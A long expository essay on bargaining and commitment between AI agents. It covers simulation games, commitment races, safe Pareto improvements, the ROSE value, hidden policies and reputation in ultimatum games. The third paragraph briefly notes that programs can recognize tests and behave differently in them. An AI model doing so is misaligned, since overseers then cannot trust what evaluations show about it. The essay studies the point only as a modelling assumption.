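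*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 that she could entrust to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000, but Bobble could instruct it to take everything. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. A counterpart can therefore keep an agent mostly honest without inspecting it every time.

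Simulation can also shift bargaining power to the player whose code is visible. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a subsidy more than covers the cost of simulating, the simulator always simulates, and the simulated player is in effect the first to commit. By the same logic, a simulated responder could commit to refusing anything below $9 and get $9, because they assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns. They also find cases where simulation hurts both players because cooperation depended on the simulated player's privacy.

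Two well-meaning agents can fail to reach a deal even when they can see each other's code. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent and copies its move, but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. It therefore defects against a cooperative opponent that takes too long to simulate. Programs can also recognize some tests and behave differently in them. Kovařík and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the AI either can't tell when someone is simulating it or can't react.

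### Is refusing an offer a threat?

Much of the LessWrong discussion of bargaining combines two pieces of advice: refuse unfair offers, and never make threats or give in to them. A post from July 2026 argues that they conflict. Suppose a proposer plans to offer $1 of $10 because it wants to keep the rest, not because it wants to hurt the responder. The responder announces that it will refuse anything under $5, leaving both with nothing. Refusing would cost the responder money, and it makes the announcement only because it expects the proposer to give in. The post compares this to a manipulative partner who threatens to end a relationship over one load of dishes. If one should ignore such threats, it's unclear why the proposer should raise its offer.

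The payoffs of a game don't determine what is fair, although several commenters replied that a demand for $5 is fair and a demand for $9 isn't. Another commenter showed this with an example in which Alice and Bob are dividing apples. Bob claims more because each apple is worth two units of utility to him and only one to Alice. He could have doubled his units without changing anything he does, so this difference doesn't justify a larger share. If he says instead that he is hungrier, Alice can answer that he is also heavier. They need a standard from outside the game, and a proposer with a different standard will still regard the refusal as a threat.

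Another reply defines a threat by comparison with a default action. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying, in order to rent the flat to someone who will, is acting in his own interest anyway, as is a car seller who refuses $5,300 because another buyer will pay $6,000. A responder who refuses $2 and gets nothing is carrying out a threat if the default is to take the money. If the default is that nobody owes anyone a deal, the responder is merely declining one. The commenter didn't know of a solid formal way to choose the default.

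A third reply is that some refusals are legitimate and others are threats. Telling someone you will hit them unless they give you money is a threat, but warning a burglar that you will call the police is not, because society accepts calling the police and wants people to yield to it. On this view, refusing less than half is legitimate and refusing less than $9 is extortion. The commenter admits that it's very hard to say in general which consequences are legitimate, and bargaining agents from different companies may have no shared culture to settle the matter.

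One commenter instead drops the rule against giving in to threats. A proposer facing a demand for $8 would then follow Yudkowsky's rule for greedy responders and meet the demand only occasionally. This answer is the most useful for someone designing an agent because it depends on payoffs rather than on how "threat" is defined. The proposer still needs a fair split to calculate how often to give in. But without a rule like Yudkowsky's, an agent that never yields to threats and a responder that always refuses unfair offers could both follow the standard advice and end up with nothing.

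### Samin's rule for giving in

Mikhail Samin proposes a similar rule for games in general. An agent works out the fair division and tries to agree on it. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better by accepting the fair division.

His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get 0, and if neither does, each loses 100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2, and Samin takes this as the fair result. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then expects

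5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85

which is less than 2. The driver following Samin's rule loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 for never giving in and 1 for always giving in. This is the acceptance formula again, with a crash in place of a refused offer. The 3 percent risk may be a reasonable price for deterrence when the worst outcome is a lost sale, but the rule could be very costly if a "crash" meant a war.

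Calculating that probability requires knowing the other side's payoffs. If an agent knows nothing about them, Samin advises it not to give in at all. A commenter objected that a driver should swerve for a boulder rolling down the road, so agents would have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied, much as Yudkowsky does about the farmer's field, that a boulder is a threat only if somebody created it to influence the driver. Another commenter pointed out that a company could send a subordinate with no authority to change its offer. One answer is to treat the subordinate's fixed offer as the sender's own act, but the agent then has to find out who the sender is and why they sent the subordinate.

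Another objection is that the threatener can use the same reasoning. The target wants a policy of not rewarding threats so that others won't make them, and the threatener wants a policy of carrying out threats regardless so that targets will give in. Each wants its own policy to stay fixed while the other side adapts, and Samin's rule doesn't determine which side must adapt.

### Commitment races

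A commitment race occurs when each side benefits from fixing its policy before the other does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malicious past behaviour created their options. He warns that because such agents give in to whoever has already committed, they will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

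Suppose two agents, A and B, would normally split $10 equally, but either can lock itself into demanding $6 before they meet. An agent that hasn't locked in a demand will accept the remaining $4. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in $6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | $5, $5 | $4, $6 |
| **A locks in $6** | $6, $4 | $0, $0 |

An agent that locks in a demand for $6 of the $10 first, and lets the other see it, gains a dollar. If the agents choose without seeing each other's choices, then in one equilibrium each locks in a fifth of the time. Locking in and not locking in both earn $4.80 on average, and the agents lose the whole $10 in 4 percent of deals. Greedier demands lead to much larger losses. If the agents can lock in $9 instead of $6, each does so four fifths of the time in the corresponding equilibrium. They then lose everything in 64 percent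 of deals and expect only $1.80 each.

DiGiovanni describes a case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until some time later. Each AI might avoid a conflict by committing to demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But each has a reason to leave out this exception, because a counterpart that knows about it can exploit it by demanding more.

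*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. By April 16, 2025, its author had found a "potentially fatal flaw". The paper now claims only that if two commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution may prevent a small disagreement from becoming a disaster. Yudkowsky's formula limits the damage in a similar way, since two agents that each claim $6 still reach a deal about two thirds of the time.

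Another proposal would impose a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on the others' decisions. The proposal acknowledges that the delay can start new races. The delay also requires a system that all the agents use and can observe, which separate companies would have to build together.

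### Safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is aimed at reducing the harm when agents make incompatible demands. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever their original strategies were and even if they disagree about what is fair.

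One example is a simulated conflict. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor an additional goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone making threats then has a reason to target the new goal, and carrying out the threat doesn't harm anything the agent originally cared about.

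A third is renegotiation, which applies more directly to the $10 example. Both agents still demand $6, but if each can see that the other also uses a renegotiation program, they can fall back on a less harmful outcome when their demands conflict. DiGiovanni reports that he and his colleagues proved a result in 2024 in which no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. Here, each agent would get $4, and the last $2 would go to waste. Armstrong's method would give the same result. An 80 percent chance of an equal split would also be worth $4 to each agent on average.

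The fallback can encourage larger demands. With it, an agent that commits to demanding $6 gets $6 from a flexible counterpart and $4 from a committed one. An agent that stays flexible gets $5 from a flexible counterpart and $4 from a committed one. Committing is never worse and sometimes better, so both agents do it and get $4 each. Without the fallback, they could have expected $4.80 each. Adding the fallback is safe for agents whose demands stay the same, but it can make both worse off if they raise their demands because of it.

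DiGiovanni recognizes this problem and considers two conditions that an agent might impose before taking part. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, this must also be the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 percent with that knowledge, meets only the first condition. The two agents in the $10 example could do this. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

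These proposals require much more visibility than the acceptance formula, for which a proposer needs to know only the responder's acceptance probabilities. The 2024 result assumes that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that the agents choose their commitments independently and don't expect a counterpart that opts out to bargain harder against those that take part. CLR plans to investigate whether surrogate goals could work with less information, since a counterpart might only need to verify that an agent's goals had changed. It also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. DiGiovanni says that, anecdotally, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

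### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, is a proposed way to divide gains that gives agents less to gain from threats. An older method called the CoCo value rewards a player for finding better ways to hurt the other. The ROSE value instead considers what each player could gain by moving first, and averages over both orders. With two players who can pay each other, player 1 receives

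T / 2 + (S₁ − S₂) / 2

where T is the largest total the two can produce together. S₁ is the most that player 1 could gain by choosing its move first and then paying player 2 just enough to cooperate, and S₂ is the same amount for player 2. In the $10 game the players are in the same position, so each gets $5. The used car sells for $6,500.

Suppose player 1 acquires a button that costs player 2 $100 when pressed. Pressing it would lower what player 2 could get by refusing to cooperate, so player 1 could pay $100 less for its cooperation. But pressing it would also lower their joint total by $100, so S₁ stays the same and player 1 gains nothing from having the button.

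This protection covers harm that player 1 can inflict whatever player 2 does, but not conditional threats, which damage only the outcomes the threatener dislikes. The threat to refuse a lowball offer is conditional, because the money is lost only if the offer is too small. The post that introduces the ROSE value acknowledges that such threats are still advantageous, though in proportion to what the threatener gains and not to the harm it can do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the players have to bargain over which to use.

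The ROSE value assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. The player who moves second can also see the probabilities behind the first player's move, though not the move itself. The ROSE value's inventor leaves open how to extend it to players with private information, such as a buyer and seller who both conceal their price limits.

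## What changes when the proposer cannot see the responder's policy

The acceptance formula protects the responder when the proposer can read the responder's acceptance curve. Otherwise, the proposer has to make the same offer to firm and soft responders.

### Replying to the average

Suppose a share d of responders are soft and accept a particular lowball offer with probability a, while the rest accept it with probability r. A proposer that can't tell them apart succeeds with probability d × a + (1 − d) × r. With k and F as before, the lowball offer earns no more than the fair one when

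k × (d × a + (1 − d) × r) ≤ F

so the firm responders can accept with a probability of at most

r = (F / k − d × a) / (1 − d)

In Yudkowsky's example, a proposer offers $3 and keeps $7 if the responder accepts. Firm responders accept 70 percent of the time and soft responders, whom he calls doves, accept 90 percent of the time, so the proposer earns an average of $4.90 against firm responders and $6.30 against soft ones. If a fraction d of responders are soft, the proposer expects 4.90 + 1.40 × d dollars, which exceeds the $5 from an even split once more than one responder in 14 is soft. Above that threshold, proposers should offer $3 to everyone, unless the firm responders refuse more often.

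| Share of soft responders | Highest acceptance rate for the rest | What the rest expect from a $3 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| 7.1% (1 in 14) | 70.0% | $2.10 |
| 20% | 66.8% | $2.00 |
| 50% | 52.9% | $1.59 |
| 70% | 28.1% | $0.84 |
| 79.4% | 0% | $0.00 |

A soft responder's expected payoff from a $3 offer is $2.70 in every row. When more than about 79 percent of responders are soft, they accept often enough to make that offer profitable, and the other responders cannot deter it.

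If soft responders accept $1 as readily as $3, lower offers are harder to deter because the proposer keeps more each time one is accepted. A $1 offer, which leaves the proposer $9, becomes impossible to deter once 62 percent of responders are soft, compared with 93 percent for a $4 offer. If 70 percent of responders are soft, the firm minority could therefore make $3 offers unprofitable by refusing most of them, but proposers would offer $1 instead.

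Among the Californian students, 45 percent accepted $3, well below the 71 percent at which proposers would stop losing by offering it. This holds even if those students always accepted $3 and the others never did.

### Who pays for the deterrence

A responder that refuses low offers bears the loss from those refusals alone, but when policies are hidden, every responder benefits from the better offers that result. This creates a free-rider problem, because each responder does best if the others refuse low offers while it accepts them.

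Take 100 responders, of whom 20 are soft and accept $3 offers 90 percent of the time. The other 80 are firm and accept them 66 percent of the time, just under the limit in the table. A $3 offer then earns a proposer $4.96, so proposers that maximize their expected earnings offer $5. Suppose one proposer in ten offers $3 anyway, by mistake or because it considers that fair. A soft responder then averages $4.77 and a firm one $4.70.

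A firm responder that turns soft gains 7 cents, but it also raises what a proposer earns from a $3 offer by a little under 2 cents. After three such changes, the $3 offer earns $5.01, and every calculating proposer switches to it. Soft responders then have an expected payoff of $2.70 per deal, and firm ones $1.98. Each of the three responders that changed would have gained 7 cents if the others had stayed firm.

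*Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) follows the same process over time in a simplified game. Proposers make either a fair offer or one particular unfair offer, and responders either accept everything or refuse the unfair offer. The model uses replicator equations, in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less. As long as any proposer is unfair, responders who accept everything earn more than those who refuse, so their share keeps growing. Proposers move toward fairness while the share of accepters is below F / k.

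The outcome therefore depends on the starting mixture. If the accepters pass the threshold before all the proposers become fair, all the proposers end up unfair and all the responders accept. If the proposers all become fair first, some refusers survive, because nobody makes the unfair offers they would lose money by refusing. When the unfair offer is close to nothing, about half of all possible starting mixtures end in fairness, because refusing costs so little that accepters spread slowly. The proportion is lowest when the unfair offer is about a quarter of the pot.

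Even the fair outcome looks fragile. Under the same equations, a small but steady number of unfair offers would let accepters become more common until they passed the threshold, unless new refusers kept arriving.

Arioli and colleagues also consider a single proposer that knows only the probability of meeting an accepter. When they average over all starting mixtures, even an offer of almost nothing has about a 70 percent chance of being accepted, so the proposer should make one. To match what people do, they count only the starting mixtures that end in fairness and fit an exponent to experimental data. The model then predicts offers of at least 34 percent, close to the 65:35 splits they cite from laboratory bargaining. Because they chose the formula to fit such data, the agreement is weak evidence that people's refusals arose this way.

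### How often the proposer has to know

An individual responder has a reason to be firm only if some proposers can find out that it is firm. Suppose a proposer knows the responder's policy with probability s. A proposer that knows the policy offers $5 to a responder that would refuse $2, and $2 to one that would accept it. A proposer that doesn't know the policy offers $2.

A responder that always accepts gets $2 from every proposer. One that always refuses $2 gets $5 from proposers who know its policy and nothing from the rest, for an average of $5 × s, where s is the share of proposers who know the policy. Refusing therefore earns more than accepting only if s is above 40 percent.

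Probabilistic retaliation lowers this figure considerably. If a responder accepts $2 with probability 0.6, an informed proposer expects only 8 × 0.6 = $4.80 from offering $2, so it still offers $5. The responder now expects $1.20 from each uninformed proposer, and its average is

5 × s + 1.20 × (1 − s)

which exceeds $2 when s is above about 21 percent.

The pattern holds for other offers. If uninformed proposers offer q dollars out of $10, outright refusal is profitable when s is above q / 5. The threshold falls to close to q / 10 for a responder that accepts with a probability just under F / k. The two thresholds are 20 and 10 percent for $1 offers, and 80 and 40 percent for $4 offers. Firmness is hardest to justify against mildly unfair offers, because a responder that refuses $4 gives it up for the chance of one more dollar. This is another reason to accept such offers most of the time.

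These figures are illustrative and assume that informed proposers never make mistakes and that uninformed ones keep offering the same amount however responders behave. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, drop the second assumption. In their simulation, each agent has a minimum demand, an offer it makes when uninformed, and a highest demand it will meet when it knows what the responder wants. Agents that earn more leave more copies of themselves. As proposers learn the responder's demand more often, average demands rise. Offers from uninformed proposers rise too, because the responders they meet are firmer on average. One agent's firmness can therefore improve the offers that strangers make to others, and this shared benefit is also the source of the free-rider problem.

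If proposers always know the smallest share a responder will accept, responders come to demand far more than half, for the same reason that a responder with a visible policy can get $9 by refusing anything less. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real bargaining would go that far, since proposers can commit too.

Firm responders benefit when proposers can recognize them, while soft responders do better unidentified. If firm agents could easily prove their policies, proposers could reasonably treat any agent without a proof as soft. An unsupported announcement wouldn't have this effect, because soft agents could make the same one.

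### When the proposer sees a commitment imperfectly

So far the proposer has either known the responder's policy exactly or known nothing about it. Often, though, it will have evidence that is usually right, such as a description of the agent or a sample of its behaviour. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slightly imperfect evidence may be no more useful than none.

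Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, test Bagwell's result with a small game. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. Each cell of the payoff table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. The leader would earn more from C whatever the follower does, so if the follower can't see the leader's move, both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the move, the leader plays S, the follower matches, and the leader gets 4.80, a gain of 1.60 from being able to commit visibly.

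Suppose the follower gets a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower that is certain the leader played S will treat a C signal as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could play C and get 6.40, so the follower had no good reason to be certain. If the follower is instead certain that the leader played C, it ignores an S signal, and the leader has no reason to play S. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and it eliminates the leader's advantage however rare the errors are.

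van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 percent noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. A C signal is then equally likely to be a true C or a misread S. The follower always matches an S signal, and answers a C signal with S about 49 percent of the time. That is just enough attention to make the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader expects about 4.78, nearly the full 4.80. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the point to larger games. Except in special cases, at least one outcome that is subgame perfect without noise has equilibria close to it when the noise is small.

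In bargaining, the responder is the leader because it fixes its policy before the proposer makes an offer. Suppose the responder is either firm, meaning it refuses $2, or willing to accept $2, and the proposer offers $5 or $2 after seeing a signal of that policy. If the proposer always offered $5, a firm responder would never have to turn down money, so it would have no reason to secretly accept $2. Bagwell's argument therefore requires the proposer to offer $2 occasionally, perhaps by mistake. A responder that the proposer believes is firm then earns more by secretly accepting those offers.

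The mixed equilibrium still protects the responder. The responder is firm about 98 percent of the time if the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, and about 84 percent of the time if the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. A proposer that gets a "soft" signal has a 3/8 chance of facing a refuser, so it expects 8 × 5/8 = $5 from offering $2 and is indifferent between the two offers. But in another equilibrium, every responder is soft, and every proposer ignores the signal and offers $2.

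Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium agents will reach, so Huck and Müller ran an experiment with 120 economics students in Berlin, 40 at each of three noise levels. Each student played five rounds, always against a new opponent. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Without noise, it fell from 15 to 14, apparently because some students grew bored. Leaders facing 10 percent noise at first played much as Bagwell predicted, but moved away from his prediction with experience.

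The students knew all the payoffs and the exact error rate, which two agents from different companies might not know. Learning doesn't always favour the leader. Schlag (2001) reports an analysis of the noisy game under many evolutionary and learning processes, almost all of which allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

A small penalty for observing a commitment can undermine its value as much as noise does. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's move slightly lowers the follower's payoff, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower couldn't observe the move at all. A follower that is already certain of the leader's move has no reason to look. Commitment regains its value if the players are prone to error, presumably because the follower can then learn something by looking. For bargaining agents, the penalty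 might be the computation needed to test a counterpart's policy, which is small but not zero.

Hidden instructions raise a related difficulty because an AI agent usually bargains for someone else. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which committing through a delegate helps even though the other side can't observe the arrangement. The benefit depends on the kind of delegation, whether repetition is possible, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. In an ultimatum experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), however, responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate and the proposer couldn't see the arrangement. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. They could expect the same of an AI responder with secret orders to refuse, and its owner would then lose from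 both the refusals and the low offers.

### Evolution without reputation

Some researchers have asked whether refusing low offers could spread among agents even if proposers knew nothing about their responders. If it could, agents might become firm without needing a way to show proposers their policies.

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) simulates 100 agents. Each has an offer and a minimum demand, and plays every other agent in both roles. A randomly chosen agent then copies another's strategy, with a preference for high earners, or occasionally adopts a completely random one. If the preference for high earners is very strong, offers and demands fall toward zero. If it is weaker, average offers settle between 30 and 50 percent of the pot and average demands between 25 and 40 percent, close to human behaviour.

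Part of the explanation is that refusing a low offer hurts the proposer more than the responder. Suppose an agent that offers and demands $4 of a $10 pot meets one that offers and demands $3. The $4 offer is accepted, so the proposer gets $6 and the responder gets $4. The $3 offer is refused, and both get nothing. By refusing, the more demanding agent gives up $3 and the other loses $7. When mutations are rare, usually only two strategies compete at a time, and a strategy succeeds by earning more than its rival. The most successful strategy is then to offer and demand a third of the pot.

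When mutations are common, an agent faces all kinds of opponents at once and does best by offering half and accepting any offer. At intermediate mutation rates, the most successful agents reject offers below some minimum and offer more than that minimum themselves. None of this is deterrence, because no proposer responds to what a particular responder would do.

Rand and colleagues also had 140 people play the game online for 40 cents. People who said it was harder to tell who around them was successful made higher offers and demands. The model predicts this if people are less inclined to copy high earners when success is unclear. That result depends on one survey question, and people who answered it differently may also have differed in other ways.

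Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the random mutations produce most of the fairness. A completely random new strategy offers and demands half the pot on average, so when the population's offers and demands are low, mutations push them up, whether or not fairer strategies earn more. When they reran the model with mutations that changed offers and demands by at most 10 percent of the pot in either direction, the averages fell substantially. Weakening selection for high earners brings the averages back up, but only because behaviour drifts toward the middle of the range. With very weak selection, offers and demands also become almost unrelated, unlike in experiments.

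Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They reported qualitatively similar results with small mutations, and noted that the most common strategy in their simulations was fair, which drift toward the middle wouldn't explain. Akdeniz and van Veelen instead argue that if refusing can only lose money in such models, lower demands should always be more common than higher ones. But in the experiments they pooled, more people had minimum demands between a quarter and a half of the pot than below a quarter.

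Akdeniz and van Veelen also test whether people might simply be selfish and careless. Someone who cares only about money has no preference between accepting and refusing an offer of nothing, so careless players should accept it half the time. The fitted acceptance rate for real people is significantly lower. They conclude that a model has to include some benefit from being the kind of agent that refuses, such as better offers from proposers who can recognize that kind of agent.

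*Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) models 1,000 agents whose offers and demands vary randomly around a typical value. After a refusal, the same pair may play again. Random variation alone raises offers, because proposers leave a margin to avoid refusals, but it does not affect demands. Demands rise only when the chance of another round after a refusal is about 80 percent or more, because a responder can then hold out for a better offer.

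With a moderate chance of another round, average offers fall slightly, since proposers can risk a low offer and try again. When another round is almost certain and behaviour varies a lot, agents demand more than they would offer. Ichinose and Sayama don't claim that this is the main reason people are fair. It is also little help with a final offer, since no round follows.

### When the valuations are hidden too

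In the $10 game, everyone knows what a deal is worth. In the used-car example, a buyer that values the car at $8,000 may not know the seller's minimum. If the seller turns down $5,300, it may be refusing an unfair share of the gain, or it may value the car at more than $5,300.

Suppose the car is equally likely to be worth $5,000 or $6,000 to the seller, and sellers use the acceptance formula. A $5,000 seller considers $6,500 fair and refuses $5,300 about 44 percent of the time. A $6,000 seller always refuses $5,300 because it would lose money by accepting. After a refusal, the chance that the seller is a $5,000 seller is only 31 percent, so most refusals of this offer are not responses to unfairness. A buyer that estimates a seller's policy from refusals has to account for the sellers who refuse to avoid a loss.

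The formula can still deter the low offer. The buyer's expected gain at each price is:

| Price offered | $5,000 seller accepts | $6,000 seller accepts | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,300 | 56% | 0% | $750 |
| $6,500 | 100% | 67% | $1,250 |
| $7,000 | 100% | 100% | $1,000 |

The buyer should offer $6,500. Prices between $6,000 and $6,500 are worth slightly less because of the formula's small margin. The $5,000 seller gets its fair price, but the $6,000 seller considers $7,000 fair and turns down $6,500 a third of the time, even though both sides would gain from the sale. Although neither side is trying to exploit the other, one deal in six fails, and each failure costs $2,000.

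Hidden values can also protect a seller that accepts any price covering what the car is worth to it. If both kinds of seller did this, a buyer offering just over $5,000 would succeed half the time and expect to gain about $1,500. The buyer would do better to offer just over $6,000, which would always succeed and leave it almost $2,000. The seller that values the car at $5,000 would then gain about $1,000, because the buyer raised its offer to avoid being refused by the other kind of seller.

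The seller has a similar problem if it doesn't know what the car is worth to the buyer, because it then doesn't know k or F. Suppose the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and either $7,000 or $9,000 to the buyer. An offer of $6,000 splits the gain equally with the first buyer, but gives the seller only a quarter of the gain from a sale to the second. If the seller always accepts $6,000, both buyers will offer it and the seller gains $1,000. To deter the second buyer from offering $6,000, the seller has to accept that offer slightly less than two thirds of the time. The second buyer then offers $7,000, but the seller also loses about a third of its sales to buyers for whom the car is worth only $7,000.

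If the seller refuses even lower offers often enough to deter both buyers from making them, it averages $2,000 from the richer buyer and about $667 from the poorer one. The policy is therefore worth using only if more than a quarter of buyers are the richer kind. Honest buyers bear part of the cost, which they can avoid only by proving what the car is worth to them.

Refusals can be unavoidable even when both sides know each other's valuations. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* analyses an ultimatum game in which the responder sees the offer imperfectly, as an agent might if a contract's value depended on complicated terms. If the responder accepted whatever it saw, the proposer could make the terms worse without the responder noticing. In equilibrium the responder therefore has to refuse sometimes, and the less clearly it sees the offer, the greater the risk of refusal. When the game repeats,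 the responder can earn something only if the proposer also sees the responder's impression of the offer.

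## Repeated play and a reputation for refusing low offers

A proposer that can't read a responder's policy may still know what the responder did in earlier deals. Refusing a low offer can then bring the responder better offers later, so even one that cares only about money has a reason to refuse at a loss today. This works whether the responder keeps meeting the same proposer or meets new ones that can see its record.

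### Imitating a responder that never gives in

The basic argument comes from two 1982 papers, one by Kreps and Wilson and one by Milgrom and Roberts. In it, proposers think there is a small chance that a responder is a stubborn type, which refuses every lowball offer however much it loses by doing so. An ordinary responder, which tries only to maximize its earnings, can profit by imitating the stubborn type, because each refusal makes proposers think it more likely that the responder is stubborn. Abreu and Gul build on this idea in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) and note that a slight initial suspicion that a party is stubborn can become a strong belief as the other side watches it.

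Suppose a responder will negotiate two $10 deals, each with a different proposer, and the second proposer will see what happened in the first deal. Each proposer can offer $5 or $2. An offer of $2 leaves the proposer $8 if the responder accepts, so it earns more on average than an accepted $5 offer only if the chance of refusal is below 3/8. Both proposers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the responder is stubborn.

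In the last deal an ordinary responder accepts $2, because no later proposer will see its decision. If it also accepts $2 in the first deal, it reveals that it is ordinary and earns $4 in total. If it refuses, it earns nothing now but may get $5 from the second proposer. It can't refuse every time, though. If all ordinary responders did that, a refusal would tell the second proposer nothing, and that proposer would offer $2. In equilibrium, ordinary responders refuse 18.5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 responders, the numbers would be:

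| First decision | Stubborn | Ordinary | Chance that the responder is stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the offer) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Refuses $2 | 100 | 167 | 37.5% |
| Accepts $2 | 0 | 733 | 0% |

One refusal therefore raises the second proposer's estimate from 10 to 37.5 percent, the level at which $2 and $5 are equally good offers for it. In equilibrium it offers $5 two thirds of the time, so a responder that refused the first offer gets $4 on average, the same as one that accepted.

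The first proposer still offers $2 in this example, since only 267 responders in 1,000 would refuse. When more deals remain, a smaller chance that the responder is a stubborn type is enough to make proposers offer $5. With n deals left, including the present one, they offer $5 if they think this chance is above (3/8)ⁿ.

| Deals left | Doubt needed to deter a $2 offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
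| 3 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

If there are 20 deals and proposers think one responder in 100 is stubborn, the first 16 proposers offer $5, and the responder doesn't have to refuse any of them. The seventeenth offers $2, and an ordinary responder accepts about 82 percent of the time. The incentive to refuse fades because fewer deals remain in which to earn back the $2 lost by refusing.

The initial doubt is essential if everyone knows which deal will be the last. Suppose proposers are certain that the responder is ordinary. It will accept $2 in the last deal whatever it did before, so refusing in the second-to-last deal gains it nothing. It will therefore accept $2 in that deal too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

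The argument works even if the stubborn type isn't fair. If proposers think that some responders refuse anything below $9, an ordinary responder can imitate those responders instead. A responder that follows the acceptance formula can't build this kind of reputation, because it accepts $2 offers 62 percent of the time, and its first acceptance proves that it isn't the stubborn type. Its record can still help it, but proposers need to see many decisions before they can estimate its acceptance rate.

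### What evolves when past deals become known

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, asked whether a visible record of past play could lead agents to refuse low offers even if none of them reasons about stubborn types. In their models, each agent plays both proposer and responder, and strategies that earn more become more common.

In a simple model of the game, agents can make only a high or a low offer, say $4 or $1 out of $10. Some agents offer $1 and accept anything. Soft agents offer $4 but would accept $1, while firm agents offer $4 and refuse $1. If agents have no information about past play, the population always ends up offering and accepting $1. This is because soft and firm agents earn the same when everyone offers $4, so their shares of the population drift at random. Once enough agents are soft, those that offer $1 can spread.

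A little information prevents this. Suppose agents that normally offer $4 sometimes learn that a responder is soft and offer it less, so soft responders get 50 cents less from them on average. Firm agents now earn more than soft ones when both meet generous proposers, and the random drift stops. The outcome then depends on the starting population. If it contains only firm, generous agents and agents that offer $1 and accept anything, the firm ones take over unless the $1 agents make up more than 65 percent of the population. Nowak and colleagues also show that random disturbances favour the fair outcome in the long run, however small the reduction.

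They then simulated 100 agents that could choose any offer and any minimum demand. Each agent played about 50 deals in each role per generation and left offspring in proportion to its earnings. Offspring inherited their parent's offer and minimum demand with small random changes. A fraction of the population heard about each accepted deal. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual offer and the lowest offer it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, it offered slightly less than usual, which exposed responders that would accept less.

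When no agents heard about past deals, offers and demands fell close to zero. Both moved toward half the pot, with demands slightly below offers, as a larger fraction of agents heard about each deal or as the number of deals per generation rose. This didn't require the same two agents to meet more than once.

Proposers in this simulation learn only about offers that responders accepted. Refusing a low offer therefore helps a responder by keeping that offer off its record. This setup would suit a market that publishes completed sales but not failed negotiations, as long as the published prices are accurate.

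The equal split arises partly because Nowak and colleagues excluded agents that demand more as responders than they keep for themselves as proposers. They report that without this rule, proposers that knew every responder's minimum would end up offering almost the whole pot, much as in Akdeniz and van Veelen's simulation.

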